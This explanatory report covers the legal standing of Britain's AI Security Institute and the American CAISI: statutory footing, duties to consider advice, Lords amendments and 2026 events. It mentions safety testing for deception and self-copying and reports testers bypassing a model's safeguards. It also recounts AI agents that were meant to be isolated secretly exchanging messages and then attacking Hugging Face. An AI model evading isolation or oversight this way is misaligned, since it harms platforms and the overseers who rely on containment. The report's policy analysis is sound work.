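# The legal status of government AI safety institutes and the duty to consider their advice

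## What are AI safety institutes, and what does statutory status mean?

An AI safety institute is a government body of technical staff that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Official names differ and keep changing. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since taken a third name, which is the title of its official NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new wording matches an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) traces the order's effects on NASA through internal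 agency documents.

No legislature voted on any of these changes. Most institutes exist because a minister or president decided to create them, and few governments are legally required to consider the institutes' advice.

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate in Seoul in May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya and the European Commission. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to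 share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

### What an institute does, and what a regulator does

Most of an institute's work centres on testing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's policy paper on its institute's mission, names four areas for early tests. Staff would examine whether a system could help someone commit cybercrime or build a chemical or biological weapon, and what harm it might do to society, for instance through manipulation or biased output. They would also try to break its safeguards, and look for signs that it could escape human control by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

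Staff start a test, which specialists call an evaluation, by deciding what they want to find out. They then pick benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a known scoring method. They fix the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for marking them, since a change in either can make two results impossible to compare. After that, they try repeatedly to draw out the model's best performance, because a badly framed task can make a capable system look weak. They keep logs throughout, partly to catch errors in the test itself. The network's members completed joint guidance on these steps in 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it.

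British ministers gave two reasons for evaluating AI systems inside government. Most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have.

Institutes also research safeguards and the tests themselves. The British paper singled out the problem of evaluators underestimating what a system can do. Some institutes write guidelines too, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts standards as a core function alongside research and cooperation. Institutes report their findings to ministers, officials, other governments and companies, and publish some of them. This is their advisory role, which has fewer formal procedures than their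 other functions.

*Public bodies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, defines a regulator as a body that sets rules and enforces them, often by inspection or audit. An institute without regulatory powers can neither set rules nor enforce them. If its staff find a dangerous capability, they can tell the company and ministers, but they cannot order the company to delay a release, hand over documents or pay a fine. The British paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

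Access to the models also depends on consent, because AISI receives them before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, from October 2026, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed AISI was testing the newest systems, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. A legal right of access would have given British ministers grounds to demand the models, though it might not have secured access to a model that a company held in another country.

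Institutes typically lack powers, but the definition doesn't require this. IAPS found that all three institutes in what it calls the first wave (Britain, the United States and Japan) lacked them. Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out that the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network, can exercise legal powers under the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's main AI law.

### How a public body comes to exist

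Governments create public bodies in several ways, and the method determines who can later change or close them. Britain has a usable set of categories, which the Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* set out for departments in 2016.

The simplest form is a team inside a ministry, which British officials call an office or taskforce. The minister sets it up at will, usually without legislation, and civil servants staff it. It has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign a contract or go to court in its own name; the department does those things. Most such teams last less than three years. They are much quicker to start than any other form, so a government in a hurry will tend to begin with one. The Cabinet Office tells departments to treat a new public body as a last resort, and under the UK government's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*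 each proposal for an arm's-length body needs a fully costed business case and the approval of Cabinet Office and Treasury ministers.

An executive agency has its own management and publishes its own accounts, but it legally remains part of its department, as the UK government's *Public bodies* guidance explains. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, is one. The UK government's *Executive Agencies Guidance* describes agencies as permanent, meaning that they have no planned end date, not that ministers cannot close them. Agencies exist to deliver defined services, which the Cabinet Office distinguishes from policy advice, so an institute whose job includes warning ministers would not fit the category well.

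An arm's-length body has its own leadership, and ministers fund and oversee it without running it day to day. British officials also apply the term to executive agencies, but the standard case is the non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, which stands outside the department and usually has its own legal personality. An act of Parliament often creates this distance from ministers, but it doesn't have to. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies* (2013) describes "non-departmental public body" as an administrative classification, not a legal one, though it notes that those with executive functions typically have a basis in statute.

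A statutory body gets its existence, functions or powers from an act of the legislature. The act may create an organisation, or a single post whose holder uses a department's staff and money. A statutory body can also be "arm's-length", a term that describes how much independence ministers allow it rather than where its authority comes from.

| Form | Who can change its mandate | Who controls its budget | Who picks its leaders | Who can close it |
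|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team inside a ministry | The minister | The minister, from the department's money | The minister or senior officials | The minister |
| Executive agency | The department | The department | The minister appoints the chief executive (through a civil service process) and the chair | The department, after consulting the Cabinet Office, unless an act created the agency |
| Arm's-length body without a statute | Ministers, who set its strategic framework | Ministers, mostly through a grant | Ministers normally appoint the chair and board, and have a say on the chief executive | Ministers, after the same consultation |
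| Statutory body | The legislature, for whatever the act lays down | Usually ministers, unless the act provides otherwise | Whoever the act names, very often ministers | The legislature, unless the act lets ministers do it |

Parliament has to approve departmental spending in every case, but it votes on large totals, and ministers decide how much of them a small unit gets. People tend to misjudge the bottom row of the table. A statute protects a body's existence and its listed functions, but it protects the budget and appointments only if the drafters included them. A minister who cannot abolish a statutory body may still be able to halve its grant or leave the post of chair vacant. A government with a secure majority can also repeal the act, though it would have to do so openly, after a debate and a vote.

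The executive can act much faster when an institute's basis is administrative. CAISI came about when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025). In Britain, the same freedom has recently benefited the institute. In October 2026, ministers promised AISI another £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The government had named a new vice-chair a month earlier (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

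The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to figures in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Both bodies were first set up administratively, so legal form does not explain the gap, which arose because the two governments wanted different amounts of this work.

### Four things that "statutory" can mean

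People who call for an institute to have a "statutory footing" may want any of four things. One is legal existence, which means that an act establishes the body and the executive alone cannot abolish it. Another is power over companies, such as a right to demand access to a model or stop its release. A third is independence from ministers, which depends on who chooses the leaders, who sets the programme of work and who decides whether to publish findings. The last is a duty on ministers to consider the body's advice. That duty binds ministers but gives the body no new authority over anyone else.

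An AI safety institute can have legal existence, powers, independence or a right to have its advice considered without having the others. Parliament could pass an act establishing an institute but leave ministers free to choose its director, dictate its tests and ignore its reports. The institute would then have only legal existence. Alternatively, Parliament could leave the institute's engineers as a team in a ministry and give the minister a power to inspect AI companies, which the engineers would use on the minister's behalf. The team would then have powers, but no independence or legal existence of its own. Without any act, the minister could publish a promise never to interfere with the team's findings, which would make the team independent for as long as the minister kept the promise. Finally, a clause in an unrelated act could require ministers to consider the team's advice before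 buying AI systems for public services, without changing anything else about the team.

Some of these cases resemble real bodies. An expert committee, as the Cabinet Office uses the term, usually has no statutory basis and sits within a department that funds it and supplies its secretariat. The Cabinet Office's guidance nevertheless treats the committee's advice as politically independent, and directs departments that want to control their advisers to a different arrangement. The Institute for Government observes that public bodies with advisory functions tend to have the most independence from ministers. That may be because ministers lose little by allowing it when they can disregard the advice.

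IAPS records the criticism that the first institutes' close relationship with AI companies, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An act that made an institute independent of ministers would not solve that problem, particularly if the institute still needed the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

### Grades of duty

A duty to consider advice can be weak or strong. In rising order the grades are:

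- Discretionary advice: no specific legal provision obliges the minister to seek, consider or answer it.
- Duty to consult: the minister must ask for the body's advice before deciding.
- Duty to have regard: the minister must take the advice into account, but need not follow it.
- Duty to respond: the minister must answer the advice, usually in public and by a deadline, with reasons for any departure from it (also called "comply or explain").
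- Binding advice: the minister must carry out the advice once stated conditions are met.

Legislators can combine the grades, for example by requiring a minister to consult a body and then publish reasons for rejecting its recommendations. They can also attach a duty to only some decisions.

AISI's advice to the British government falls in the lowest grade, but it can still be useful. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter. It warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he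 would chair, and asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records.

Few bodies with a statutory right to a reply could expect a faster one than AISI received. But Burnham chose to reply and to make the letter public. If the same warning had conflicted with his government's plans, AISI would have had no legal means of getting a reply.

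## What is the legal position of the British institute?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a team inside the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of the government. No act of Parliament created it, lists its functions or gives it powers. Its GOV.UK page describes its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

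Ministers did not need an act of Parliament to set up AISI. Under British law they can hire staff, ask companies for help and spend money that Parliament has voted to their department, much as a private employer could. But they cannot compel anyone without an act. AISI's engineers can therefore test any model that a developer chooses to give them, publish what they find and write to the Prime Minister, but they cannot demand a model, and a developer that stops cooperating breaks no law. The department would have to sign any legally enforceable agreement with a developer.

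Ministers also set AISI's budget, which is roughly $80 million a year, not counting the extra money they promised in October 2026. A later minister could shrink the institute without Parliament voting on it.

### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

AISI used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham's new government broke up that department in July 2026, and peers used an urgent question to press ministers on funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's appointments, which suggests that the institute moved there within about two months of the break-up.

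DSIT's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq. The people who test AI models for the government and the officials in charge of a bill that might regulate AI developers now answer to different ministers.

Parliament had no part in AISI's transfer, and no legislation had to be amended. Powers that an act confers are harder to move, as the same bill shows. It gave certain national security powers to "the Secretary of State", a title that covers most heads of department but not the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the minister who usually runs the Cabinet Office. To let the Chancellor use those powers too, the government had to propose an amendment, number 101 in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026).

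The move may well have helped the institute. Its new department works directly for the Prime Minister, and when AISI wrote to Burnham in November, he answered within a day. But he could move the institute to another department as easily as he moved it to this one.

### The promise of a statute

Ministers once said that they would put AISI on a statutory footing "to strengthen its role". *Government responds on governance of AI*, by Emma Radmore, summarises the reply in which they said this, which was to a House of Commons committee that had examined the governance of AI. The government also agreed that Britain needed legislation specific to AI, which would apply to the small number of organisations developing the most powerful systems, and said that it would consult on this shortly. The reply still used the name AI Safety Institute, so it predates the renaming of February 2025.

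The promise, as Radmore summarises it, does not specify what the statute would contain. Strengthening a role suggests more than protection from abolition, but it could mean powers over companies, independence from ministers or a right to have advice considered. Ministers never had to choose between these, because the bill did not appear. In June 2026 a peer was still asking about "the promised AI Bill".

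Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 24 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". He said this remit covered serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. He added that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department handled through other programmes.

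Kyle presented these as the priorities the team had always had. That is only partly true, since the government's 2023 paper on the institute's mission included biased output among the harms that early tests would cover. If an act had listed AISI's functions, he would have had to go back to Parliament to drop one. Because no act did, he could change the name and narrow the remit in a statement of about a page, which did not mention legislation.

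In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025) replied in a written answer, *AI Security Institute*, that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and that the country's expert regulators were best placed to do it. She wrote that well-designed regulation could make the adoption of AI both fast and safe. In October a peer asked whether AISI's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, gave nearly the same reply and noted that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI.

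Under regulation at the point of use, whoever supervises an activity also supervises the AI used in it. A health regulator would supervise a diagnostic tool, for example, and a financial regulator a lending model. The approach has advantages because those regulators know what harm looks like in their own fields.

The ministers' defence of sector regulators does not answer the question about AISI, and neither minister gave a yes or no. AISI examines the most capable general-purpose models, often before anyone has put them to a particular use, and a hospital regulator has little reason or ability to inspect the company that built one. Lloyd acknowledged that the most advanced systems pose "distinct opportunities and risks". In its earlier reply to the committee, the government had planned to leave uses of AI to sector regulators and to write a new law for the few companies developing the most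 advanced models. In the 2025 answers, ministers defended the role of sector regulators but did not mention the law for developers.

The position had hardly changed a year later. On 16 July 2026, a peer complained in the Lords that AISI "does not have powers to compel companies to engage" and asked when regulation would arrive. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026), the official record, the minister offered a "regulation for growth Bill" and said that the government would legislate where it needed to. Asked again whether an AI bill would bring more clarity, the minister replied that the government would always look for gaps in the law. The minister also said that the government relied on AISI's advice, though no law obliges it to ask for that advice.

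### What voluntary access has achieved

Anthropic, an American developer, gave AISI early access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before releasing them in 2026. Fable is essentially Mythos with safeguards added. On 16 June a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records a subsequent demand that ministers accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" and give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

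The minister neither confirmed nor disputed this account. The minister said that AISI had tested the models and that the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its technical authority on cyber security, to advise British companies and regulators on protecting themselves. The minister added that many basic precautions would limit what the new models could do. On legislation, the minister said that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks in their own fields.

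Early access was clearly useful here because the government learned about the models' capabilities before the public did and could warn the organisations most likely to suffer from them. AISI also gave its findings to the developer, and it publishes results that other people can act on. But AISI had no say over the release. Anthropic alone made that decision, and it could weigh the findings against its own interest in launching.

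The exchange does not prove that the decision was wrong. Skilled testers usually find some way round a model's safeguards, and nobody in the debate established how serious these weaknesses were or how far Anthropic had reduced them before the launch. When another peer asked whether the company was fixing the flaw, and mentioned signs that it was reluctant, the minister praised AISI's "great relationships with frontier developers" without settling the question.

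By then neither model was available. One peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw them from anyone who was not a US citizen, and the minister confirmed that they were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Peers disagreed about the motive. One described an abrupt shift from no regulation to total control, while another said that American officials had used existing laws to act on security flaws. Nobody claimed that AISI's findings had prompted the order. British testers had examined the models before the launch but could only report what they found, whereas the American government could force the models off the market.

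The minister attributed AISI's access to developers' respect for it: "That is why it has early access". If that is right, the access depends on developers continuing to respect AISI and on nobody else intervening.

In the autumn of 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. The AI minister gave an assurance in October that AISI was testing the newest systems. This shows that testing continued, but not that AISI could have done anything if testing had stopped.

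This weakness differs from the one in June, when Anthropic had given AISI access and then made its own decision. In the autumn, the reported obstacle was the developers' home government, which is not a party to the voluntary agreements. The companies cannot easily defy that government, so a developer might have to refuse British testing even if it wanted it.

An act of Parliament would help less with this problem than with the other. Ministers could threaten to keep an untested model off the British market, but that would harm British users too. Elle Smith's UnHerd opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models.

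### Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Without an AI bill, peers turned to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill extends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which require operators of essential services and some digital businesses to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The bill adds data centres, firms that manage other organisations' IT and companies that control large electrical loads. Separate regulators enforce the rules in each sector.

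The bill reached Grand Committee in the House of Lords in the summer of 2026. Grand Committee meets away from the main chamber and doesn't vote, so peers often table amendments there to make ministers explain their position. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) collects the proposals up to 26 August. The table lists six that name AISI. In the table, "digital service providers" are businesses such as search engines, and the Information Commission regulates them.

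| Amendment | Who would owe what to whom | Would it bind ministers? |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Tarassenko, on guidance | Digital service providers that rely on AI would have to follow guidance from AISI, as well as from the Information Commission, when managing cyber risks | No |
| Baroness Kidron, on small firms | AISI or the Information Commission could decide that a small digital service provider poses a disproportionate risk; the firm would then owe the same duties as a larger one | No |
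| Baroness Kidron, on "red lines" | Providers of certain AI products would need AISI's approval before offering them in Britain | No |
| Baroness Kidron, on digital sovereignty | The Secretary of State would have to consult AISI and three other named bodies about measures of Britain's dependence on foreign technology | Yes, with a duty to consult |
| Baroness Harding, on incident reports | Digital service providers would owe a follow-up report on a serious incident if AISI or the Information Commission asked for one | No |
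| Lord Clement-Jones, on powers | The Secretary of State would have to ensure that AISI can set standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them and order their suspension; developers would have to comply | Yes, but only to confer the powers |

Companies would have owed most of these duties to AISI. The duties would have made the institute something like a regulator, but ministers would have remained free to ignore its advice.

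Kidron's red lines clause went furthest. A provider would have had to demonstrate that its product could not cross any of the listed red lines, which included evading human oversight or shutdown, copying or improving itself dangerously, attacking critical infrastructure, helping hostile groups develop weapons of mass destruction, and manipulating people at scale. AISI would then have assessed and approved the product before anyone in Britain could use it. The clause covered only AI products that count as "relevant digital services", and Kidron tabled a separate amendment to bring AI into that category.

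The main difficulty is the burden of proof. A tester can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting the model to use it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try the right method. In its 2023 paper, the government had refused to let the institute declare any system safe, probably partly for this reason. Kidron's clause would have required the institute to make a very similar declaration. The clause also set no deadline for AISI's decision and provided no appeal, so a slow or mistaken assessment could have kept a harmless product off the market indefinitely.

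Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, drafted his clause more cautiously. AISI could have used its new powers only over frontier systems that met criteria set by the Secretary of State and whose capabilities posed a material risk to the networks that support essential activities. Ministers would have had to make regulations covering notice, representations and appeals. AISI would have had to take account of proportionality and relevant NCSC guidance.

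His draft clause also shows how little legal standing AISI has. It would give the powers to AISI or to any "successor or replacement body" that the Secretary of State chose. Ministers can rename, merge or close the institute whenever they like, so an act that named only AISI might soon give powers to a body that no longer existed. The extra wording solves that problem, but it would also let a minister who disliked how AISI used the powers give them to another body. AISI would gain powers over companies without any protection for its own existence or independence.

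Harding's amendment would have given AISI better information but no more authority. After a provider's full notification of an incident, AISI could have requested an interim report on the incident's status, due within at most 14 days. A final report on the causes and remedies would normally have followed within a month of the notification. The Information Commission alone would have specified what the interim report should contain. Harding's parallel amendments for essential services, data centres and managed service providers did not include AISI. If AI agents had broken into a power company, the company's reports would have gone to the energy regulator, and AISI would have received them only if someone passed them on.

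Tarassenko's amendment would have given AISI's guidance its first legal effect. The institute and the NCSC have already published joint advice on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI, but companies do not have to follow it. Mondaq attributes two more amendments to Tarassenko, numbers 85 and 86, and links all three to statutory powers for AISI. It traces the amendments to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged some 70,000 messages and files without anyone noticing, and 700 of the agents then carried out the attack. AISI's expertise is relevant to such an incident, which existing cyber rules did not anticipate.

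Only Kidron's digital sovereignty clause would have required a minister to consult AISI. Under the clause, the government would have had to publish a strategy containing a "dashboard" of measures such as the concentration of infrastructure, the exposure of British data to foreign law and dependence on foreign states. The Secretary of State would have had to consult AISI, the NCSC, the Office for National Statistics and the Competition and Markets Authority about the dashboard. AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities would have contributed little to most of those measures. The minister could also have disregarded AISI's advice without giving reasons.

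Peers proposed stronger duties in the same list of amendments, but for other advisers. Lord Birt proposed that the Secretary of State "must consider any recommendations" from a new Office for Cyber Resilience when deciding which activities count as essential. Lord Ravensdale wanted ministers to have regard to the NCSC's timetable for moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. A clause from Lord Alton and others would have required ministers to have regard to the opinion of subject experts when deciding whether to block information sharing with places that cannot guarantee a fair trial. Any of these wordings could have been applied to AISI. The peers who wanted to strengthen the institute mostly asked for power over companies instead, perhaps because companies looked like the more urgent problem after recent events.

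The gap is most noticeable in the proposal for emergency shutdowns. The Labour MP Alex Sobel first proposed, in the Commons, a power to turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported it and that the government had not endorsed it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Clement-Jones brought a version to the Lords and called it a "vital safety net".

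Under his text the Secretary of State would decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system was causing or contributing to an emergency. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and publish a review of the causes of such emergencies every six months. The clause did not require the minister to consult AISI before ordering a shutdown or when preparing the review. An emergency might leave no time for formal consultation, but the six-monthly review could easily have drawn on the institute's advice.

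Ministers did not take up the idea of a new regulator. Mondaq reports that they rejected several peers' proposal for a single cyber security regulator, and in July they had already restated their preference for sector-specific rules. They made their own proposal on AI in October.

### The government's clause of October 2026

On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a law firm's digest, adds that the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

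A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment. Its stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith describes a much broader clause than that purpose suggests. As she reads it, the clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused. Even a developer based abroad could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre in Britain used its AI model.

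She objects to the process as much as to the content. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected the following Monday to be the only real chance to examine it. This is a fair complaint about such a broad power. The promised consultation would let companies comment on the detail, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it.

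Her warning about costs is less convincing. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Those delays may be real, but Britain had no law aimed at frontier developers when they occurred, so the 7% figure cannot show what such a law would add to them.

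The clause would reverse much of what ministers had told Parliament since 2025. They had argued for regulating AI where people use it, but now wanted power over the companies that build it. Treating those companies as critical suppliers let ministers keep some of their earlier reasoning, because the power over a developer would depend on a British organisation's use of its model.

Smith and Telecompaper both describe powers for the government, and neither mentions a role for AISI. Clement-Jones's clause, by contrast, would have made the institute responsible for standards, inspection and enforcement. In practice, ministers would probably ask AISI to do the testing, since it has the staff and the experience. Its engineers could then use the minister's authority to examine a model that a developer would rather not show them. But the minister would decide when to use that authority and what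 to do with the results, and could give the work to a private laboratory or another agency instead.

Neither account mentions a duty to seek AISI's advice before deciding whether to impose a sanction. If AISI found a serious flaw during a compulsory test, the minister would have a way to act on the finding, which ministers lacked when Anthropic released its models in June. The minister could still choose not to act, and would not have to explain why.

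The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described it as still before Parliament. If the AI clause becomes law, ministers will have to settle much of the detail in regulations, which could give AISI a formal role in the testing.

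## What is the legal position of the American centre?

CAISI is an office inside NIST, the federal standards body within the Department of Commerce. The department created it in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Congress has never passed an act establishing it, so its position resembles that of AISI, its British counterpart.

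American agencies need authority from Congress for what they do, and an office without its own statute has to rely on its parent agency's. CAISI's parent, NIST, has a statute with a section on AI, which gives CAISI enough authority to run tests, write voluntary standards and sign agreements with willing developers. It cannot require an unwilling developer to hand over a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI's staff.

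Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. An appropriation pays for the centre's work but does not oblige the department to keep the office open in later years.

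### What survived the change of administration

The centre's work changed less than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks suggested when he renamed it in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has led the House efforts to give CAISI a statute, as saying that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. The centre's staff still test frontier models, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden years. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models, is its head of AI safety.

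CAISI no longer has its original aim of leading American work on AI safety and trust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing that CAISI should focus on standards because that was what NIST did well. The administration's AI Action Plan also gave CAISI a new task, directing it to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate.

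Obernolte argued for a statute because such changes are easy to make. He called it "unhealthy" for each administration to set up a new agency, and wanted one with a long-term mission. Kratsios, speaking for the administration, agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised where he had worked.

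The administration's version is milder. Sources told Mitchell that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected somebody else, and a Commerce official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two versions differ on whether he had started and on the motive. In both, the department chose him and then dropped him within days, which it was legally free to do.

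His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

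Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to complain that CAISI still had no permanent director. Khanna (2026) also claimed that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Press reports supported the claim about Burns, but Axios said only that Fall had resigned.

### The missing web page

In early May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed it to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Reuters checked the site and found that the Commerce Department had removed the page by 11 May (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Visitors first saw an error message and were later redirected to CAISI's general website.

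According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation. Deleting an announcement does not cancel the agreements it describes, and no report suggests that the companies withdrew. The deletion matters mainly because it left the public with one less way to find out which companies had agreed to what. No law required the department to publish the agreements.

### The June order and the halt to publishing

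On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. The order instructs federal agencies to develop cyber security standards for advanced models, according to Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026). It also invites developers to give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. Participation is voluntary in both versions.

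The order gave the central jobs to other agencies. A letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd lists these jobs. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials complained that this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

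A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models internally. The Journal linked the pause to worries that people could misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, and said that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

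Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that CAISI's public reports on Chinese models had warned American businesses about serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models. His letter shows that the objection was not confined to Democrats. But Budd and Gizmodo both relied on the Journal's article, which cited unnamed sources, so the letter is not independent evidence of the halt.

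The reported instruction covered CAISI's model reports in general, although the administration had a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model helps with cyber-attacks could assist attackers, and a new classified process would need rules on what to release.

The halt was either partial or temporary. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's website. It reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not stopped the model from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had nevertheless stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own plan had directed it to study.

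### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them, which led the company to withdraw both models. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) describes his letter, which Reuters saw. The administration said it feared that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could obtain the models and that the models could be used for cyber-attacks.

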